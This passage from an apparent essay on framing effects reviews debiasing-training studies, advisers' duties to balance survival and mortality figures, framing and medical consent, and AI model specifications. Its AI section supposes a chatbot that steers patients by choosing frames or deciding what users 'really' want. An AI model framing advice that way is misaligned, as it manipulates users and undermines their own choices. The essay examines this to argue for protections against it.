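The racing case is relevant to framing because the student has to look beyond a partial presentation of the facts. Comparing the failures with the successful races is a little like asking how many patients die after hearing how many survive, so a habit of looking for contrary evidence might help people find a second frame. The students' written explanations provide only limited support for this idea. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (an average of 1.45 against 2.07),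 but not significantly more arguments against it. The case also supplied both graphs, whereas a listener whose adviser mentions only survival rates has to think of the death rates unprompted.

Korteling and colleagues are more skeptical. They suggest that the students may have learned a narrow trick for testing hypotheses without becoming less inclined to favor their own beliefs in general. If so, there is little reason to expect the training to help with framing, since a patient comparing two treatments may not be testing a hypothesis.

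A shorter course has since reduced confirmation bias in professionals, at least immediately after training. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained analysts who had contributed to one European country's assessment of threats such as floods and terrorism, along with master's students in related subjects. The training lasted about 40 minutes and consisted of a scripted lecture and a group exercise using the same racing case. Among the 56 analysts and 116 students who completed both tests, confirmation bias fell by a similar amount in each group.

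Before the training, the analysts were also less biased than the students, on both general questions and questions about risk, so some kinds of expertise may help more than the philosophers' results suggest. But after the training, analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions on average. Both groups also continued to think themselves less biased than the average person, and how strongly they believed this was unrelated to how biased they were. People who judge their need for help this way would not know when to ask for a second frame. The experiment had no untrained group, and the second test followed in the same session, so the results cannot show how much of the improvement came from training rather than practice, or whether it lasted.

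### How much difference training usually makes

The broadest estimate comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), which covers 54 randomized trials with 10,941 students. In the 41 studies that measured how often students committed biases, the average scores of trained and untrained students differed by an estimated 0.26 standard deviations (*g* = 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

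An effect of 0.26 means that the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained students. If half of the untrained students would make a particular mistake, about 40% of the trained students would still make it, so training would prevent about one mistake for every ten students. That could make a cheap lesson that applies to many decisions well worth giving. But training is much less reassuring as protection against a doctor or financial adviser who chooses the frame, because most people who would have made the mistake without training would still make it.

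The racing case fits this estimate fairly well, since a drop from 72% to 59% is about a third of a standard deviation. The first *Missing* game had a far larger immediate effect, 1.68 standard deviations, but that figure compares the same people's scores before and after training, on tests designed for the biases in the game. A comparison with untrained students is a better guide to what a school or an employer should expect.

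Even 0.26 may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues judged all the trials to have an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning flaws in how the researchers ran or reported them could have distorted the results. They also saw some risk of publication bias, in which studies that find no benefit are less likely to be published. They conclude that education can reduce bias on the tasks it targets, but its effect on real decisions remains uncertain.

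*Change my mind* (2025), the University of Queensland's press release about the review, says that hands-on practice with feedback works better than lessons that only explain biases. In the review's abstract, the reviewers are more cautious and call for further research into which teaching methods work best. In a separate article, *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, they say that games did better than lectures but that confirmation bias proved almost impossible to change. Their abstract also describes representativeness as difficult to change. Yet the *Missing* games reduced both, and representativeness showed the largest improvement of the six biases. Researchers evidently cannot yet predict which biases will respond to training, so the games' success with these six is a poor basis for predicting success with framing.

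Results can also depend on who receives the training. *Mitigating cognitive biases in higher education contexts through a brief video-based intervention* (Stoycheff, Baruh and Cemalcılar, 2026) tested short videos on 1,038 teachers and learners. Everyone saw a scene designed to provoke a biased judgment, and half then saw an extra segment that put the scene in a different light. The segment reduced biased decisions by 0.51 standard deviations among teachers but only 0.11 among learners, and it helped learners only when the subtitles were in their native language. Part of this benefit doesn't show that viewers learned a skill, because the segment gave them information that the others lacked. Better evidence of learning is that teachers who saw the segment were also less biased on later, unrelated tasks, though learners were not.

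### Training aimed at framing

Korteling and colleagues found 17 experiments with a delayed test, only one of which included framing. They searched for articles on "debiasing" or "bias mitigation", so they could have missed studies that used other terms. In the experiment that included framing, Aczel, Bago and colleagues tried to teach 154 Hungarian university students about ten biases (*Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, 2015).

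Two groups of 50 attended sessions of about three hours, and a third group of 54 had no training. One trained group heard a presentation on framing with a real-life example, an explanation and advice on avoiding the effect. The other first discussed stories that differed on the surface but contained the same bias, and tried to work out what the stories had in common. These students then heard the presentation, recalled or imagined occasions when they might make the mistake, and planned what to do about it. This method, called analogical training, is supposed to help people recognize a familiar problem in an unfamiliar setting.

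Four weeks later, neither kind of training had produced a significant improvement on framing (*p* = .59). Differences at least as large as those observed would be common even if the training had no effect. The result doesn't show that the training failed, and this experiment would probably have missed a useful benefit.

Aczel and colleagues measured framing with one question before the training and one after it, each scored as right or wrong. Half the students answered the first question correctly. With about 50 students in each group, a trained group had to do roughly 20 percentage points better than the untrained group for the difference to be significant. The true improvement had to be nearly 30 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the training had worked as well as the average program in the meta-analysis, raising the share of correct answers from 50% to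 60%, the experiment would have detected the improvement only about one time in six.

A single question is also a crude measure of a person's susceptibility to framing. Students might get it right by luck, especially with only four answers to choose from, or get it wrong because they misread the story under a time limit of 30 to 60 seconds. Framing effects are differences between responses to two wordings, which a question with one correct answer doesn't directly measure. *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences* describes the Resistance to Framing task, which measures that difference more directly. People rate their preferences in seven scenarios worded as gains at the start of a long series of tests, then in the same scenarios worded as losses at the end. Using several scenarios also reduces the effect of any one lucky or careless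 answer.

The presentation and the analogical training covered the same four biases, so framing got only part of the time. The presentation took 45 to 60 minutes, which leaves about 15 minutes or less for framing. The analogical training took about two hours, or around half an hour for each bias. Students received a report on their mistakes in the first test, but they did not get the repeated practice and immediate scoring that players of *Missing* received. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a game devoted to framing could achieve.

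The only clear improvement was on a combined score for four statistical biases, such as forgetting that small samples are less reliable than large ones. Aczel and colleagues suggest that people make these mistakes because they don't know the relevant rules, which a course can teach. This might explain why students did not improve on framing, since most can already subtract 200 from 600 and only need to think of doing it. But the combined score was based on four questions and the framing score on only one, so the combined score was more likely to show a benefit.

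Statistics courses have had mixed effects on framing. Borracci, Arribalzaga and Thierer (2020), in *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, tested 79 medical students and 93 residents in Argentina before and after courses on probability and sampling, which lasted a semester for the students and two months for the residents. On a treatment problem similar to the disease problem, the students' odds ratio for the framing effect fell from 1.84 to 0.85, where 1 means no effect. The residents' odds ratio hardly changed, from 1.67 to 1.64. The residents were also still influenced by whether a question described the chance of getting better or of not getting better, and this effect was slightly larger after the course.

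Even the students' improvement is uncertain. The initial odds ratio of 1.84 could have arisen by chance, so there may have been little effect to remove. Borracci and colleagues had no untrained comparison group and gave the same questionnaire twice. They did not retest anyone months after the course, so the study provides no evidence on whether the improvement lasted.

A more convincing experiment would randomly assign people to training or no training and test them months later on new problems. Each person should see only one wording of each problem, so nobody can repeat a remembered answer. If untrained people showed a framing gap of 40 points, an experiment with about 700 people answering one question each would have an 80% chance of detecting that training had halved the gap. Giving each person several problems would reduce the number of people needed. As in the racing study, the problems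 should come from someone with no apparent connection to the training, since a real adviser will not remind people to look for the frame.

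## What must an adviser do to correct a frame, and does it help?

A rule can require an adviser to use a neutral format such as a picture, state equivalent descriptions together, add an opposing emphasis, or disclose that a frame is in use. Pictures have the most encouraging results. In one small experiment, they removed most of the effect of wording, even among experienced professionals. Giving both descriptions in numbers makes people more consistent, but they still lean toward whichever description they read first. An opposing emphasis can also help if it is as persuasive as the original. Disclosure relies most on the person receiving the advice and has the weakest support.

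### The four duties in one consultation

Suppose a surgeon tells the lung cancer patient that 90 of every 100 people survive the operation, and that 34 are alive after five years, compared with 22 of every 100 who have radiation. These figures are true, but the surgeon has used an equivalence frame by giving every outcome as a survival rate. The surgeon has also used an emphasis frame by stressing the five-year figures and leaving out the one-year figures, which favor radiation (77 alive, against 68 after surgery).

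| Duty | What the surgeon would do | What the patient would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Use a neutral format | Show 100 circles for each treatment, with survivors in one color and deaths in another | Read the chart and weigh the outcomes |
| State equivalent descriptions together | Say that 90 survive the operation and 10 die, and do the same for the other figures | Treat each pair of figures as a single fact |
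| Add an opposing emphasis | Point out that nobody dies from the radiation treatment itself and that more radiation patients are alive after a year | Decide how much the first year matters compared with the fifth |
| Disclose the frame | Explain that these are survival rates, and that surgery tends to look better when people hear survival rates | Work out the other description and correct for the effect |

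A surgeon could fulfill one of these duties and neglect the rest. For example, a chart of five-year results can show both how many patients are alive and how many have died, but leave out what happens in the first year. Some duties are also easier for an outsider to enforce. Anyone can check whether a consent form gives both survival and mortality rates, but judging whether the surgeon made a fair case for radiation requires medical knowledge.

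### Showing the numbers as a picture

*On avoiding framing effects in experienced decision makers* (Garcia-Retamero and Dhami, 2013) tested a neutral format on 60 senior police officers with an average of 16 years in the force. The officers assessed a fictitious technique for predicting whether a known terror suspect posed an imminent danger. In the positive version, the technique had correctly identified 91 of 100 suspects who committed an attack. In the negative version, it had failed to identify 9 of 100. Half of the officers read the result as a sentence, and half saw it as an array of 100 circles in two colors. Every officer saw one version in the first week, supposedly with results from Canada, and the other a week later, supposedly with results from the United States.

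Only 43% of the officers who read sentences made the same recommendation both times, compared with 90% of those who saw circles. The officers who read sentences were no more consistent than if they had tossed a coin. Similarly, 37% of those who read sentences rated the technique equally accurate both times, compared with 90% of those who saw circles. Each group had only about 30 officers, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

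The circles may have worked partly because they supplied a second frame. An officer who looks at 91 white circles can also see the 9 black ones. To test whether this was the whole explanation, Garcia-Retamero and Dhami ran a pilot study with 64 Spanish students, some of whom read both descriptions in numbers. Those who read the positive description first rated the technique's accuracy at 3.40 out of 5, and those who read the negative one first rated it at 3.01. The researchers detected no framing effect among students who saw circles. They suggest that pictures encourage people to think about the quantities more precisely. That is plausible, but with about 16 students per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

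This approach would suit a doctor. Garcia-Retamero and Dhami point out that a visual aid does not depend on the decision maker taking any precaution, since it changes the material and not the person. They also review a health study by Garcia-Retamero and Cokely with similar results. Positive wording was better at promoting condom use, and negative wording was better at promoting screening for sexually transmitted diseases. When the researchers added visual aids, both wordings worked equally well for both purposes.

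However, the circles, like both wordings, did not show how many harmless suspects the technique would flag, because all 100 circles stood for people who had committed attacks. A useless technique that flagged everybody would have scored 100 out of 100. The officers who saw circles were more confident in their recommendations than those who read sentences (5.7 against 4.7 on a 7-point scale), yet they had no better information. A surgeon's chart of deaths could likewise make a patient consistent and confident while leaving out the side effects of each treatment.

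### Giving both descriptions

The simplest duty to write into a rule is to state equivalent descriptions together. *Framing, Fast and Slow*, a 2021 research poster by Lawson, Larrick and colleagues, tested this approach with 1,846 people in two sessions at least a day apart. Everyone answered both wordings of 12 problems. One problem asked how healthy a man is if he gets 20% of his calories from dessert, and its other wording said he gets 80% from foods other than dessert. Some participants saw one wording each day, and others saw both wordings of a problem at once.

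People were more consistent when they saw both wordings at once, but the first wording could still influence their answers. In a separate study, Lawson and colleagues varied which wording came first on the page for problems like the disease problem. When the wording about gains came first, more people chose the certain option under both wordings. They had apparently answered the first wording and then repeated that answer, much as LeBoeuf and Shafir's more thoughtful students did.

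People who scored well on a test of cognitive reflection were already more consistent than others, and their advantage grew when they saw both wordings together. A rule that requires both figures may therefore help reflective patients most, although other patients need it more.

Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, found more benefit from second frames. Some people read a problem in one wording, then a competing description in the opposite wording. Others discussed the problem in groups whose members had read different wordings. Both methods greatly reduced framing effects, but discussion helped less when everyone in the group had read the same wording.

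These findings are compatible. Patients who hear "90 survive, 10 die" might choose surgery slightly more often than those who hear "10 die, 90 survive", but this gap could still be much smaller than the one between patients who hear only "90 survive" and those who hear only "10 die". A hospital could vary the order from patient to patient so that its forms did not favor surgery overall, but this would not help a patient whose choice depended on which number came first.

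Explaining how the two descriptions are connected may help. Garcia-Retamero and Dhami cite an experiment by Jou, Shanteau and Harris in which the framing effect disappeared when people learned a causal story that showed why the two messages were equivalent. A surgeon could say that the 10 deaths and the 90 survivors come from the same group of 100 patients, instead of giving two rates that a worried patient might take as separate facts.

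### Adding an opposing emphasis

To correct the surgeon's emphasis on the fifth year, someone has to bring up the first year. A patient told that 34 of 100 surgical patients are alive at five years can work out that 66 have died, but not how many died in the first year.

In *Framing and Deliberation*, Druckman and Nelson studied whether conversation limits the effect of emphasis frames. In their experiment on campaign finance reform, conversations among people who had encountered conflicting views eliminated the frame's effect, but conversations among people who shared a perspective did not.

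The hospital equivalent would be for the patient to talk to a radiation specialist as well as the surgeon. The surgeon might mention the first year because a rule requires it, but the specialist has a reason to explain why it matters and to answer the patient's doubts. Talking to friends would help less if they had all heard the surgeon's version. The same problem could arise if millions of people consult one AI adviser, since they might all bring the same emphasis to their conversations with each other.

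Requiring an adviser to mention both sides does not make them equally influential. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) tested competing frames on adults' and students' opinions about urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it. A requirement of equal time will therefore protect a patient less when the adviser is better at choosing arguments. A surgeon could give two treatments the same number of sentences and still steer the patient toward one, by describing a grandfather who had it and saw his grandchildren grow up, then reading out the one-year survival rates for the other.

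### Whether a frame can invalidate consent

These experiments treat framing as a source of bias. In *Consent's Been Framed* (2015), Chwang argues that framing can do more serious damage in medicine, because a patient's agreement may no longer count as valid consent, by which he means consent with enough moral force to make the treatment permissible.

Chwang does not think every framing effect has this result. Someone who buys a bicycle after hearing that 90% of its riders are satisfied has validly agreed to buy it, even if hearing that 10% are dissatisfied would have put them off. The buyer can also give valid consent without knowing the risk of injury. The usual view in medical ethics is that a surgical patient can't, and Chwang offers two reasons for the difference. Medical decisions usually have higher stakes, which makes it more important that the patient chooses autonomously. Patients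 also can't easily find and assess medical information, whereas doctors can and should.

He then argues that both reasons apply equally to frames. A patient whose decision depends on whether she hears "survival" or "mortality" is not reasoning consistently, so she is less likely to be choosing autonomously. Few surgeons are experts on framing, but a hospital can expect somebody on the medical team to understand it, just as it expects somebody to be able to explain the risks of a scan. So if ignorance can invalidate a patient's consent, a framing effect can too.

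If Chwang is right, the problem is common. The 26-point framing gap in the cancer study by McNeil and colleagues means that, of every 82 people who would have agreed to surgery after reading survival rates, at least 26, or nearly a third, would have chosen radiation after reading mortality rates. The choices were hypothetical, and real patients may be more careful. But a surgeon with a signed form cannot tell which patients would have chosen radiation if they had read mortality rates instead.

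#### The case for framing in the patient's interest

Chwang's main opponent is the philosopher Shlomo Cohen, who argues that doctors may sometimes use frames to steer patients toward treatments that will benefit them. One of Cohen's arguments draws on Onora O'Neill's view that informed consent exists to protect patients from coercion and deception. A doctor who says that 90% of patients survive has not coerced the patient or said anything false. Chwang replies that Cohen assumes, without proving it, that only coercion and deception can invalidate consent. Drunkenness can also invalidate it, even when nobody has lied to or threatened the drunk person.

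Cohen also points out that the patient really does prefer surgery after hearing the survival rate, while the refusal the patient would have given under another wording is only hypothetical. Chwang answers that a patient who agrees to surgery without knowing the risks also really agrees, and that the refusal that would have followed a full explanation is just as hypothetical. A doctor needs consent that is both actual and free of such defects.

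Chwang's comparison with ignorance works well against these arguments, but a doctor can avoid keeping a patient ignorant and cannot avoid using some frame to describe a treatment. If no available method removes the framing effect, choosing the words most likely to benefit the patient seems better than choosing them at random. Chwang responds that doctors cannot remove all ignorance either, yet they are still ethically expected to address the most important gaps in a patient's knowledge. That is a good reason to try to correct a frame, but it doesn't settle what a doctor should do if the attempt fails.

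Cohen's view is also much more attractive for some treatments than for others. Almost everyone with a deep cut would be glad to have had stitches, so a doctor who describes stitches favorably is unlikely to lead patients away from what they want. In the lung cancer case, surgery carries a risk of dying now but offers a better chance of being alive in five years, and sensible patients can disagree about whether to take that risk. A surgeon who frames the choice "for the patient's good" has already decided for the patient how much each year of life should matter.

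#### How consent could become valid again

Chwang thinks a doctor can restore valid consent by removing the framing effect, so that a patient who consents under one description would also have consented under any of the others. He does not think stating both descriptions is enough, although the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp favor it, because the order could still matter. A patient might agree after hearing "90% survival, 10% mortality" and refuse after hearing "10% mortality, 90% survival". Lawson and colleagues later found a similar order effect with other problems. Still, if naming both rates halves the number of patients whose decisions depend on the wording, it is well worth doing, even if it cannot guarantee that any particular patient's consent is valid.

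Chwang does not accept a neutral format as a general solution either. He regards a pie chart as a third frame, and suggests that a patient might respond differently if the chart showed deaths in red instead of blue. In their experiment, Garcia-Retamero and Dhami swapped the black and white circles for half of the officers who saw them, and the colors did not affect the results. This is somewhat reassuring, but red and blue might matter more than black and white, and 30 officers are too few to rule out a small effect. A hospital could test the colors before printing its charts, though whether any format is neutral in a deeper sense is a separate problem.

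Chwang first suggests disclosure, in which the doctor tells the patient that 90% survival is the same as 10% mortality and that people tend to respond differently to the two. He calls this meta-information because it is about the information itself. If disclosure doesn't work, the doctor could try another method, such as the questionnaire by Almashat and colleagues that made people list each treatment's advantages and disadvantages. Chwang also cites a study by Thomas and Millar in which a brief instruction to "think like a scientist" reduced framing effects, and he hopes that a full explanation would do better.

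That hope looks optimistic. Advisers must make the disclosure, but it works only if it changes how the patient thinks, so it has the same weakness as other warnings. Knowing about framing effects did not protect the philosophers from them, and the more encouraging result from Baumer and colleagues is based on very few people. Chwang's disclosure has an advantage over a general warning because it includes the missing mortality rate. If patients became more consistent after hearing it, the reason might be the added mortality rate more than the explanation of framing effects.

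Doctors may also introduce a new influence when they remove a framing effect. Chwang considers a patient who, however the choice is described, would consent when told to think like a scientist but refuse when told to think like an insurance agent. Either instruction would make the patient consistent, but the doctor would in effect decide whether the patient consents by choosing which instruction to give. Chwang replies that nobody has shown that this happens, and that doctors could warn patients about it if it did. That second warning would face the same doubts as the first.

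He leaves open what a doctor should do when a patient hears a thorough explanation and is still susceptible to framing. If consent is meant to ensure fully autonomous decisions, this patient cannot give valid consent. If it is meant only to give people a fair chance to refuse, an honest attempt to explain may be enough. The second standard is easier for hospitals to meet, but it would allow a doctor to recite the explanation, collect the signature and leave the patient's decision as dependent on the wording as before.

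### What current rules require

Doctors already have a duty to inform patients. According to Chwang, medical ethics changed in the late twentieth century from requiring consent to requiring informed consent, which means telling patients the important facts about a treatment. He proposes a second change of the same size, to "informed and debiased consent", and calls the proposal radical. If the surgeon in the example tells a patient only that 90 of 100 people survive the operation, the surgeon might fulfill the duty to inform, since this implies that 10 die, but would not fulfill a duty to debias.

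AI developers also write rules for their own products, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promised not to allow the use of its models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". It also listed giving users the information they need to make informed decisions as one way to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes. OpenAI's announcement of an earlier version included the aim of "avoiding steering users with an agenda". These commitments would plainly cover a company that used a chatbot to frighten patients into buying a treatment. It is less clear whether they cover a chatbot that has no agenda and says nothing false, but quotes only survival rates because the medical articles it was trained on usually do.

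In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values: serving what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and working carefully. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model is honest if it tells the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts, and it supports human agency if it leaves people better able to understand their situation and make their own choices. An answer that gives only survival rates could be entirely truthful, but it would be easier to object to under human agency, because a patient who has heard only half of the description is not in a good position to choose.

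The most relevant passage is OpenAI's warning, in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences, or a chance to think more carefully. When appropriate, it can raise these and help the user reflect. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

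This puts OpenAI closer to Chwang than to Cohen. Chwang also rejects the idea that a doctor can rely on what a patient would have agreed to under better conditions, because the patient's actual decision is what matters. The passage also seems to rule out an AI system that decides which treatment is best for a user and then words its advice to produce that choice. A mortality rate would naturally count as relevant information, so a model that followed the passage carefully might well supply it.

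But none of these passages mentions framing, or tells the model to give both descriptions of a risk, use a chart or point out its own choice of words. They state aims that the four duties would serve, and OpenAI deliberately leaves the model to decide when to act on them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use good judgment in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address. Judgment might work better than a fixed rule for emphasis frames, because nobody can list every consideration in advance. It is less useful for survival and mortality rates, because a rule that always requires both is easy to follow and anyone can check a transcript for the missing number.

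The protection a principle gives also depends on its rank in the Spec as well as its wording. Under the 2025 version, nobody outside OpenAI could override the highest-ranking rules, but much of the document consisted of defaults that users or companies building on the models could change. Mowshowitz reports that the new version has essentially the same ranking and the same commitments on manipulation and autonomy. Newsroom America describes the additions on human agency as defaults. If a requirement to balance frames were also a default, a clinic that sells surgery might be able to switch it off in its own chatbot, as long as this did not amount to manipulation.

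Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A useful example for framing would be a patient who asks only how many people survive an operation. The model could answer exactly as asked, add the number who die, or show the results for both treatments as a chart. The last two would help the patient understand more, but they risk bringing up death with someone who chose not to ask about it.

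Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models takes a different approach, which Mowshowitz describes as emphasizing character and virtue instead of rules of action. That could lead a model to correct a misleading frame that no rule covered. But outsiders would find it harder to enforce, since a regulator can spot a missing mortality rate much more easily than a lapse of character. Experiments are needed to test whether models follow either kind of document when they give advice.

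## Is there always a correct frame to restore?

There is usually a correct result to aim for with an equivalence frame, but not with an emphasis frame. A doctor who adds the mortality rate to a survival rate is trying to make the patient's choice independent of the wording. An adviser who corrects an emphasis frame must decide which other considerations deserve attention, and that decision influences the user too. Even an equivalence frame can carry useful information, which a correction may remove.

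On the standard view, equivalent descriptions should always lead to the same decision. Tversky and Kahneman called this principle of invariance "normatively indispensable". Expected utility theory, the usual account of rational choice, satisfies invariance because it ranks options only by the probabilities and values of their outcomes. These stay the same whether a surgeon mentions the 90 patients who survive or the 10 who die.

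### What a speaker's wording reveals

Listeners can learn from a speaker's choice of words. In a 2003 experiment by McKenzie and Nelson, people were more likely to call a cup of water "half empty" if it had started out full, and listeners who heard "half empty" were more likely to guess that it had started out full. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two descriptions information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice at hand from which one the speaker uses. "Half empty" and "half full" fail this test, although each implies the other.

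Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, use a short calculation to show why a rational listener should respond to framing. Let C be a fact that matters to the choice, and suppose speakers are more likely to use description A when C is true than when it is false. Then a listener should think C more likely after hearing A than after hearing the alternative, B, that is, P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

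Suppose 50 of a hospital's 100 operations are safer than average. Surgeons quote survival rates for 40 of those 50 and for 20 of the other 50, and mortality rates for the rest. A patient who hears a survival rate should infer a two-thirds chance (40 in 60) that her operation is one of the safer ones. If she hears a mortality rate, the chance is one-quarter (10 in 40).

According to Sher and McKenzie, a patient who is told that 90 survive also learns that the surgeon chose to say this rather than that 10 die. They agree that two statements that imply each other must support the same conclusions, but "the surgeon said that 90 survive" does not imply "the surgeon said that 10 die". They would therefore weaken the principle of invariance to require the same decision only when descriptions are information equivalent.

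In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested whether such inferences are enough to produce a framing effect. They asked students to imagine recruiting a high school basketball player with a "quite unusual" record. Students who read that he made 40% of his shots rated his value at 4.93 out of 10 on average, and those who read that he missed 60% rated it at 3.42.

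Other students read the same descriptions but estimated how often a typical player makes his shots. They guessed 42% if they had read "made" and 49% if they had read "missed". The researchers then gave each estimate to a new student as a fact about typical players. All of these new students read that the recruit made 40% of his shots and missed 60%, so none of them saw a one-sided description. They rated him at 5.50 if their estimate came from someone who had read "made", and at 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed". This gap of about one point was smaller than the original gap of 1.5, but the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

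The experiment shows that inferences can produce a framing effect, but not that they usually do. People rating a player might not think about typical players unless someone asks them to. The final group also read other students' guesses presented as facts, and Leong and colleagues can't rule out that the pleasant associations of "made" influenced those guesses.

If people use wording to fill gaps in their knowledge, those who already know what is typical should rely on it less. Leong and colleagues asked 364 people to rate a prospective professional basketball player described either as making 60% of his free throws or as missing 40%, which is very poor by professional standards. The estimated gap between the two wordings was 2.27 points for people who got every question wrong on a six-question basketball quiz and 0.56 for people who got them all right. On a problem about a medical treatment,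 the gap was about 2.4 points regardless of basketball knowledge. However, an unplanned analysis found the basketball pattern only among women. Men showed no framing effect on the basketball problem, whatever they knew about the sport.

These results suggest that specific knowledge protects people against framing effects better than general expertise does. A philosopher who understands framing effects may still not know what survival rate is normal for an operation.

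#### Where the argument is weaker

The responses to the disease problem and the lung cancer study are harder to defend as inferences from the wording. In the encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie leave open whether their argument extends to risky choices like the disease problem. In the cancer study, each patient read about both treatments in the same terms. A surgeon who quotes only the survival rate for surgery may be hinting that surgery is good, but one who quotes survival rates for both treatments is not obviously recommending either.

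Mandel (2022) objects in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference* that the descriptions in framing experiments are sometimes not equivalent, in which case the responses aren't evidence about people's rationality. For instance, people might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. But this can't fully explain framing effects, since the wording still affected investors who read that they would keep "exactly" a third of their money.

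Wording is also informative only if the speaker would have used different words in different circumstances. If a bicycle seller always advertises the percentage of satisfied rather than dissatisfied riders, a buyer learns nothing about a particular bicycle from that choice. The same is true of a chatbot that quotes survival rates for every treatment. A patient who has learned to take hints from a doctor's wording could mistake the chatbot's wording for a hint.

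Listeners can understand an implication correctly and still end up with a false belief. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which imply that boys set the standard. Across two experiments with 1,593 people, those better at detecting such implications were more likely to say that the group treated as the standard was naturally better at math. In the first experiment, they said this after reading a report that girls and boys had performed equally well.

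When a frame does carry information, an adviser can state that information directly. Suppose 90 of 100 patients survive an operation, and a surgeon mentions the survival rate because it is unusually good for that operation. If the surgeon adds that 10 die, the wording is balanced, but the patient still has to guess whether 90 is good. The surgeon can answer that by telling her the usual figure is 80. The students who read both of the basketball player's percentages still needed this kind of comparison, and their ratings depended heavily on what they had been told was typical.

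### Can a rational person hold conflicting frames?

In *Rational framing effects*, Bermúdez (2022) defends a different kind of framing effect, in which people know that two descriptions fit the same act and still value it differently under each. In the classic experiments, people usually don't realize that the two descriptions are equivalent, and they tend to revise their choices when someone points it out.

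His main example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play, who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon would rather follow the will of the goddess Artemis than fail his ships and people. But he would rather fail them than murder his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will means murdering her.

Bermúdez argues that these preferences can be rational. He says people always choose between outcomes under some description, and each description draws attention to different reasons. In a complicated situation, a rational person should try to appreciate all the important reasons, which means considering more than one description. The person may then have conflicting preferences.

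In *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, Lau replies that Agamemnon's preferences hold only when all else is equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea can choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee without contradiction. Likewise, Agamemnon can prefer, all else being equal, to fail his fleet rather than kill his daughter, yet decide to kill her after taking everything into account. His final decision need not depend on how the options are described, so he need not violate invariance. Weisel and Zultan (2022) similarly object that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes, which people routinely trade off against each other.

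Lau's account fits anyone who eventually reaches a settled view. On this account, an adviser should aim to help the user consider every aspect of the question until the way it is described no longer affects their view. But this works only if the user's values are enough to settle the question.

Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, argue that framing effects are sometimes rational. Invariance, the principle that a choice should not depend on how the options are described, assumes that a rational person either prefers one of any two options or values them exactly equally. Sher and McKenzie cite Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis. His duties as a son favor staying and his duties as a citizen favor leaving, and he may have no further principle for ranking them. If one description leads him to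 stay and another leads him to fight, neither choice is a mistake, and an adviser has no correct choice to restore.

Being torn differs from being indifferent. A small bonus would decide the matter for someone who valued both options equally, but a slightly better rifle would not settle the young man's choice.

A person with incomplete preferences can end up worse off over a series of choices. Suppose someone can't rank a mug against a pen. They swap the mug for the pen after hearing one description, then swap the pen for a chipped copy of the mug after hearing another. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up with a worse mug than they started with. An adviser who chose the descriptions over many conversations could exploit this, so consistency is worth protecting even when no single choice is wrong.

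In *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, Żuradzki (2022) thinks that rational framing effects may be more common than Bermúdez allows, and may occur even in many classic experiments. If so, a student who has read one version of the disease problem would still benefit from reading the other, but might reasonably remain torn after reading both.

### Choosing what to add

Emphasis frames often involve conflicts between values like the young man's. Bermúdez gives the example of an oil pipeline such as Keystone. Suppose a user has read that the pipeline would free the country from dependence on Middle Eastern oil, and asks an adviser about it. An adviser with a duty to balance that frame could choose from at least three others:

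- The pipeline would create jobs and lower fuel prices.
- It would continue the long history of taking land and heritage from Native American peoples.
- It would increase environmental damage and risk.

All three frames are defensible, and each would change what the user is deciding. With the environmental frame, the user has to weigh energy security against pollution. With the Native American land frame, the user may ask whether anyone has the right to build there without the owners' consent, however much oil the pipeline would carry. With the jobs frame, the user has two reasons to support the pipeline and none to oppose it.

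Presenting all four frames would be fairer than presenting two, but the adviser would still have to choose their order and wording and decide that four were enough. Giving each frame equal space doesn't solve the problem either. Bermúdez lists two frames on each side, but an adviser who divided environmental damage into climate, water and wildlife would have four against the pipeline and two in favor. Nobody can say which count is neutral without first deciding how much the environment should matter.

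Even the name of a policy can be a frame. Bermúdez describes a British local tax of the 1980s that some called the "community charge" and others the "poll tax". The first name suggests that it is fair for everyone to pay the same for the same services, while the second draws attention to the tax's inequity. An adviser could call it a "flat-rate local tax", which is less loaded but still emphasizes that everyone pays the same.

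### Is an unframed opinion any better?

An adviser cannot avoid these choices by saying as little as possible. Flusberg and colleagues point out that speakers also frame a message by what they leave out. Silence also leaves in place whatever frame the user already had. Someone who has heard only about the jobs a pipeline would create does not have a neutral opinion just because the adviser adds nothing.

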